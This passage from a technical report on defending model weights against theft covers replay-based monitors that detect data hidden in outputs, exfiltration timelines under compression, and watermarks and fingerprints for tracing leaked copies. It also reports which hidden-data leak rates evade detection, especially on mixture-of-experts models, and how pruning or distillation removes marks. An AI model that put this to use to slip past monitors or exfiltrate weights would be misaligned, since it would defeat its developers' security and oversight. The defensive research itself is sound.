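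new evidence = old evidence × (1 + bet × (event − allowed rate))

The event is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The allowed rate is a cautious upper estimate of how often harmless answers contain one. The monitor sets the bet using only earlier answers. Suppose the allowed rate is 10% and the bet is 5. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If 10% of answers have mismatches, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. If half of the answers have mismatches, the evidence reaches about 430 after 12 answers.

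The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%, however long the monitor runs, for the same reason that a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they estimated the harmless rate too low. They run seven versions of the monitor with different minimum gaps and average the evidence.

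They tested the monitor against two attackers. The weaker one did not know the seeds and leaked 0.10–0.18 bits per token. The monitor caught this attacker in every run on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The 1,000 runs for each model reshuffled the same 250 answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate tests. An alarm set to go off as soon as the older classifier put a token in its most serious category missed this attacker every time and went off in every harmless run.

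The stronger attacker knew the seeds and leaked data more slowly. The table shows the share of runs in which the monitor raised the alarm within 250 answers.

| Model | Harmless mismatches, share of tokens | Leak rates tested, bits per token | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (dense) | 0.40% | 0.007, 0.018, 0.036 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 0.55% | 0.010, 0.026, 0.047 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
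| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture-of-experts) | 1.65% | 0.007, 0.017, 0.030 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture-of-experts) | 1.75% | 0.010, 0.024, 0.046 | 0%, 0%, 2% |

The monitor may work better than these misses suggest, because 250 answers is a very short test. The four-chip server from the cost example would produce that many in under a minute. The researchers also had only 125 harmless answers to set each allowed rate from. If none of 125 answers contains a given kind of mismatch, the monitor still has to allow for a rate of up to 5.6%. With none in 12,500, it would have to allow for only 0.06%, which leaves much less room for a leak.

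More data won't help if the harmless rate keeps changing. New software, new chips or a different mix of customers can all shift it, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say the owner may then need to recalibrate. The owner also needs to calibrate during a period when the server is known not to be leaking data. If an intruder is already leaking data during calibration, the monitor will treat the leak as normal.

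### How long a slow leak would take

The leak rate gives the time needed to steal a whole model:

days = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (hidden bits per token × output tokens per day)

Suppose a company sends out 500 billion tokens a day, or about 1 TB of text, and the intruder hides data in all of them. At 0.03 hidden bits per token, that is 15 billion bits a day, or 1.9 GB. The table shows how long it would take to send out the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The 1.15-bit column assumes the weights are compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model before retraining it.

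| Hidden bits per token | Situation | 16 bits per parameter | 4.5 bits (NVFP4) | 1.15 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No check, weight data in place of answers | 2 days | 14 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 0.09 | Upper limit on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model | 356 days | 100 days | 26 days |
| 0.03 | Not caught in 250 answers on that model | 2.9 years | 300 days | 77 days |
| 0.007 | Slowest leak tested | 12.5 years | 3.5 years | 329 days |

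Compression can shorten a theft enough that the model is still useful when the theft is complete. If the theft takes 300 days, the owner will probably have released something better by then, but a model stolen in 77 days could still be one of the best in the world.

Using every token is an extreme assumption, because the intruder would have to control all the servers and the accomplice would have to see all the answers, including those sent to honest customers. If the accomplice received only 0.2% of the traffic, the share of accounts that Brown and colleagues thought an intruder might control, the theft would take 105 years instead of 77 days.

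An intruder who doesn't mind being caught can ignore the check and send data as fast as the egress limit allows, so the owner needs both the check and the limit. At the example site in the previous section, an intruder who shut out every customer could send a 1-bit copy in 6.5 hours. The verifier therefore has to work continuously, and the team has to respond within that time. This looks feasible: if the owner replays one answer in 1,000, the check catches the weaker attacker on the 30-billion-parameter model after about 14,000 answers, or 38 minutes of output from the four-chip server. By then the attacker has leaked about 60 KB.

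Replay also helps protect small files, for which a cap does little. At 0.03 hidden bits per token, stealing the 100 MB adapter from the earlier example would take 53 days instead of 2.4 hours. But none of these measures protects a password or an encryption key, since leaking a 256-bit key takes only about 8,500 tokens at that rate.

### Checking a compressed model

The verifier has to run the model in the same number format as the server. Karvonen and colleagues include the format, the weights and the sampling settings in the specification that the verifier checks. If the server uses NVFP4 and the verifier uses the original 16-bit weights, rounding will cause mismatches that look like tampering. Raising the tolerance to accept these mismatches would let an intruder hide more data in the outputs.

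The same sensitivity allows auditors to detect an unauthorised change of format. Karvonen and colleagues compared the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at 16 bits with a 4-bit version. With 300 tokens from each version, their score ranked the 4-bit one as more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time. Detecting it while keeping false alarms below 1% took closer to 1,000 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache took between 3,000 and 10,000.

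Customers can use this test to check whether a company is serving them a cheaper version of an open model. Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama-3.1-8B with the randomness turned off, so they needed no seeds. One provider that advertised an 8-bit version matched the 8-bit reference. Two of the providers that differed most were using an older prompt format, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a provider has compressed the model. Customers can't run this test on a closed model because it requires the weights.

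Mixture-of-experts models are harder to check. In the four-model test, they had three to four times as many harmless mismatches as the dense models. Tiny rounding differences may send a token to different experts, which then produce noticeably different scores. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that the models also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. The extra mismatches are still a concern because most of the largest open models use this design.

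The published tests may also understate the problem for 4-bit models. Both Karvonen and colleagues and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 16-bit models for their honest servers, and the second group processed one request at a time. A busy server handles many at once, which adds variation. Four-bit activations could add more, since a tiny difference can push a value to the next point on a coarse grid. An owner should measure harmless mismatches on the compressed model under a realistic load before relying on these leak rates.

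Using the same chips and software for the verifier keeps harmless mismatches rare. On the 30-billion-parameter model, mixing two generations of NVIDIA chips hid the smallest changes that Karvonen and colleagues tested. But a verifier that runs the same software may have the same security flaws. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running an older version of the code, from before any suspected break-in, or having a separate team operate the verifier.

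### What replay costs

Reading a finished answer is 3 to 10 times faster than writing it, and the owner needs to replay only a sample. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If only one answer in a million does, the same chance requires a sample of 4.6 million. At the average answer length in the Qwen test, that is still only about 0.3% of the daily answers from a service producing 500 billion tokens a day. However, the check may not recognise every altered answer in the sample, so slow leaks require larger samples.

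Long prompts make replays more expensive, because the verifier has to process the whole prompt and can't rely on the cached results that save the server computation on repeated prompts. Even if each replay cost several times as much as the original request, replaying one request in 1,000 would add less than 1% to the cost of serving.

Replay can also find faults, which can offset its cost. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A company might reasonably install the system for quality control and get the security benefit as well.

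A mathematical proof that the server ran the right model would let someone check an answer without having the weights, but producing one is far too slow for routine use. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model once and proving a sample of the calculation took about 13.9 hours, after 5.4 hours of preparation. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

Honest customers lose some privacy, because the owner has to store their conversations and may read the flagged ones. Rinberg and colleagues propose counting each account's suspicious tokens under a temporary pseudonym, so that staff look at an account only when its total is high.

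### What the owner has to trust

The guarantees depend on several parts of the system being beyond the intruder's reach:

- **The verifier.** It holds another copy of the weights, so it needs protection too. It only has to send out a verdict, which allows a much lower egress limit than a server that answers customers.
- **The records.** They must include every answer exactly as it left, so the system that keeps them has to be outside the server, like the egress meter.
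- **The choice of sample.** An intruder who could predict which answers the verifier will replay would leave those alone.
- **The seeds.** If an intruder can choose them, the check no longer limits how much data gets out.

Replay also can't detect data that leaves outside the text, for example in the timing of messages. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a design that covers both the records and these other routes. Devices on every cable out of a data centre would record fingerprints of all traffic, and an auditor could later compare these fingerprints with the data the operator hands over. A separate gateway would remove signals hidden in timing and packet headers. The researchers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

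*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies replay to international agreements on AI, where neither side trusts the other's hardware. Replay means rerunning an approved calculation to predict a data centre's output. The more accurate the prediction, the less data from undeclared work the output can contain.

Speculative decoding complicates the check. The server has to record how it accepted or replaced each drafted token, and the verifier may have to run the drafting model as well. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely draft token, which gives an intruder more tokens to choose from when hiding data. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested speculative decoding, so an operator who uses it can't yet count on a 200× slowdown in weight theft.

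## Recognising leaked weights after compression

If a model leaks despite these defences, the owner will want to prove that a suspect model is a copy and find out where it came from. The usual test for a copied file is a checksum, a short number calculated from all its bits. Changing one bit gives a different checksum, and quantisation rewrites nearly the whole file, so the owner needs evidence that survives compression.

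The owner can hide a mark in the weights before anyone else receives them, calculate a fingerprint from features the model already has, or test how the model answers secret prompts. Reading the mark usually requires the suspect file, as do most of the fingerprints below. Secret prompts also work through an API, which helps when a thief sells access but keeps the file private.

### A hidden record of time and place

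Brown and colleagues designed a watermark that records when and where the owner marked a copy of the weights. The record has 128 bits, enough for the exact time and the data centre or server. A company that marks each server's copy differently could tell which server a leaked file came from.

The software picks weights at random from one table and raises or lowers each slightly, following a secret pattern for each bit of the record. To read a bit, the owner multiplies the chosen weights by that bit's pattern of +1s and −1s and adds up the results. Suppose the record uses a million weights with a standard deviation of 1, and each bit shifts every weight by 0.006. After the multiplication, the shifts all have the same sign and add up to 6,000. The original weights are unrelated to the pattern, so they mostly cancel out, typically leaving about 1,000. Brown and colleagues chose this strength,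 a ratio of six to one.

Adding the mark took 0.1 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip once the weights and sample text were loaded. The software uses the sample text to choose shifts that hardly affect the model's predictions. Brown and colleagues recovered the whole record after fine-tuning the marked model on 1.2 million tokens. They report that fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, but the true rate was presumably well below that, because their error-correcting code can reliably repair only about 7 wrong bits in 511, or 1.4%.

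The paper does not test the watermark against its strongest compression method or against deliberate removal. A thief who used that compression method would reduce the weights to about 1 bit each and retrain the model on a billion tokens, more than 800 times as much text as in the watermark test. The paper also marks only one table, which a thief might prune or replace, so an owner should mark many layers.

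In theory, compression alone should not erase the mark. If the weights follow a bell curve and the thief keeps only their signs, the signal falls from 6 times the noise to about 4.8 times, which would still give fewer than one wrong bit in a million. A shift can survive even if it is much smaller than the gap between two grid values, because it pushes some borderline weights to the next value. The effect of retraining is harder to predict, because retraining moves all the weights, and Brown and colleagues did not measure how far a billion tokens of it would move them.

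An owner who serves a 4-bit model would have to add the mark before rounding. The owner would then have to quantise each marked copy separately, which takes much longer than 0.1 seconds.

### A different mark for each customer

A company that gives its weights to many customers needs to know whose copy leaked. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) gives each customer a 16-position code with four possible values at each position, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The owner trains once, producing 64 small sets of changes to the attention weights, then adds 16 of them to make each copy. For the smallest model, training took 1.3 hours on one chip and making a copy took 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer.

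Each set of changes steers the model towards a particular expert when the model is given a secret phrase. The owner can read the code from the attention weights, from the experts the model chooses, or from its answers to 128 prompts. To read it from the weights, the owner needs the unmarked original for comparison.

The researchers could recover the full code from the attention weights even after plain rounding or GPTQ had reduced them to 2 bits. They could also do so after removing half the experts from the marked layers, as expected, since this doesn't change the attention weights. Reading the code from the model's choice of experts was much less accurate after that pruning, with only 33–59% of positions correct.

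Customers could also try to obscure their marks by averaging several copies. With 10,000 customers and the standard code, the owner could still identify every member of a group of up to five.

Liu and colleagues' marked models kept an average of 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on four tasks, and the score of Moonshot's Moonlight model on a programming test fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. They call the loss of quality negligible, but it is larger than NVFP4 usually causes, so a company should test a marked model as carefully as a compressed one.

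### Fingerprints and false matches

A fingerprint needs no preparation, so it also works for models that leaked before their owners marked them. However, every copy of a model has the same fingerprint, so it can't show which customer or server a copy came from.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six fingerprints on 56 models from seven families. Each family included fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions. The paper counted two models as a match if their similarity was at least 0.5.

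| Fingerprint | What it compares | Related models recognised | Unrelated models wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, one by one | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal activity | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP, the paper's own method | Changes in activity from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

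REEF matched everything partly because its similarity measure has a statistical flaw. With 200 samples of 8,192 values each, it gives two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976. Correcting the flaw lowers this to 0.001, but unrelated language models still score between 0.61 and 0.80, probably because models trained on similar text represent it in similar ways. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because even after the correction, one small Qwen3 model scored higher against a model from another family than against its own chat version.

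TrFP runs 200 private texts through both models and measures how strongly each layer changes its input, how that strength varies between neighbouring layers, and how far the result has moved from the start. It uses only the sizes of these changes, so its measurements stay the same when someone reorders a model's channels, a change that does not alter the model's answers.

Comparing weights directly is much less reliable after structured pruning. Tang and colleagues tested versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had pruned to 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters. PCS showed almost no similarity to the original and ICS stayed below 0.58, but TrFP still gave a clear match. TrFP also recognised versions after extensive further training, which is encouraging for owners who worry that a thief will retrain a stolen model. The tests did not include models compressed to 1 bit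 per weight.

The zero in the last column comes from only 672 pairs of unrelated models, so the true false-match rate could be as high as about 0.45%. The uncertainty is greater still because the pairs share models and come from only seven families. At a rate of 0.45%, an owner who screened 100,000 public models would get about 450 false matches. A fingerprint match is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the owner should have more evidence before accusing anyone.

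A long hidden record gives much stronger evidence. An unmarked model has an even chance of matching each bit, so its chance of matching all of a given 128-bit record is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

### Prompts with secret answers

An owner can also train a model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* reports that fine-tuning or quantisation often removes these memorised answers, and that a thief can filter them out. Results vary widely between methods. *CTCC* (2025) reports that an older method called IF failed completely after 20% pruning. The method in *FPEdit* (2025) worked almost perfectly after quantisation to 4 bits. It also survived merging, which averages a model's weights with another model's, as long as the other model's share was small.

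Marks in the weights have held up better, but mostly in mild tests. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% detection after 10% pruning and treats failures beyond 30% pruning as irrelevant, because the model has lost so much accuracy by then. *EditMark* (2025) found that pruning could remove its mark, but only with a clear drop in performance on some tests. Neither result shows what happens when a thief retrains the pruned model. NVIDIA's Minitron researchers removed far more of a model and recovered most of its quality by retraining it.

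The table shows how the main methods performed after compression. The percentages for marks give the share of the mark that survived, and those for secret prompts give the share of the secret answers that survived.

| Method | Evidence | Quantisation | Pruning | Merging | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Marked weights | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not reported |
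| Liu and colleagues | Marked weights | 100% at 2 bits | 100% with half the experts removed | All found when five copies were averaged | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers | At least 84% at 4 bits | At least 71% with half the experts removed | – | None on unmarked originals |
| *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark* | Marked weights | Still detected | Nearly 100% at 10% | – | – |
| Tang and colleagues (TrFP) | Internal activity | All recognised | Clear match from 7 to 1.3 billion parameters | All recognised | 0 of 672 pairs |
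| *FPEdit* | Secret prompts | Nearly 100% at 4 bits | – | 99–100% with a 20% share, 58% with 30% | 0% |
| IF, as tested in *CTCC* | Secret prompts | – | 0% at 20% | – | – |

### Why distillation erases some marks and not others

Distillation removes a mark in the weights because the student never receives the teacher's weights. The student is also unlikely to learn the teacher's odd answer to a secret prompt, since its training data would have to include both.

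A mark in the outputs can pass to the student because it is part of what the student learns to imitate. Suppose the teacher slightly favours a secret half of the vocabulary. Ordinary text takes 50% of its tokens from that half, while the student, having picked up some of the habit, takes 55%. The owner can test whether this is chance:

z = (tokens from the secret half − half of all tokens) ÷ (0.5 × √all tokens)

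In 1,600 tokens of the student's text, 880 would come from the secret half instead of 800, giving z = 80 ÷ 20 = 4. Chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 30,000 tests. If only 51% of the tokens came from the secret half, the owner would need 40,000 tokens to reach the same value. A weak mark can therefore still be good evidence if the owner can collect enough text, although the test would need more tokens than this in practice because real tokens are not fully independent.

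*Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) applies this idea to training data. The marks include an unusual preference for the passive voice or the present continuous tense. The researchers looked for these marks in models trained on the marked text, including after pruning and quantisation. A competitor could weaken such a mark by rewriting the answers before training on them.

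The studies in the table provide little evidence about distillation. Liu and colleagues assume that the thief lacks the resources to distil a model on a large scale. Tang and colleagues include "distilled" models, but these belong to the same families as the originals, so the test does not show whether a fingerprint passes from a teacher to an unrelated student. An owner worried about unauthorised distillation should therefore mark the outputs as well as the weights.

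### The Mistral leak of January 2024

The best-known leak of a marked model began around 28 January 2024, when a user called Miqu Dev posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user posted a link on the forum 4chan the same day. Hugging Face's *miqu-1-70b* page lists three quantised files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, or about 2.9, 4.7 and 5.6 bits per parameter.

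Users soon suspected that the model came from Mistral, because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and "miqu" could stand for "Mistral quantised". On 31 January, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model" (post reproduced in Dataconomy, 2024). Mensch added that Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

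The statement does not explain how the watermark worked, whether it survived in the leaked files or whether it identified the customer. Mistral may have used the watermark to find the customer, but with only a few candidates it could also have used ordinary records. The case shows that companies were already marking the copies they gave to customers, but it is not evidence that such marks work.

Mistral did not get the model back despite the mark. Mensch suggested on Hugging Face that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to have the model removed. The files were still online ten months later. By then, other users had converted them back to a 16-bit format, and one had stacked overlapping groups of layers to build the larger model described on Hugging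 Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* page.

### What an owner can do with a match

A match can support a lawsuit or a demand that a website remove the files. Liu and colleagues expect owners to obtain suspect weights through court orders, among other routes. The owner should deposit the secret patterns and a dated description of the test with an independent party before any leak, so that nobody can claim the owner invented the mark after the leak.

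A mark that is unique to each copy can also help to find the leak, because investigators can see which server's or customer's records to search. It doesn't prove that the customer leaked the weights, since the customer may have been the victim of a break-in. The time recorded in the mark is when the owner marked the copy, which could be months before the theft. An owner could narrow down the date of the theft by changing the marks in every layer daily. If a thief then took twelve days to send the weights out, different layers of the stolen copy would carry different dates.

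Tracing works only if the owner finds the copy or something that uses it. A government that runs stolen weights on its own isolated machines gives the owner nothing to test and has little to fear from a court. Even when the owner wins in court, anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them.

For a model that leaves its owner's servers, it makes sense to give each copy its own mark, keep a fingerprint of the original and prepare secret prompts for testing services that offer only an API. The owner should then compress a marked copy to 4, 2 and 1 bits per weight, retrain it and check which of the three methods still work, because published tests rarely go that far.
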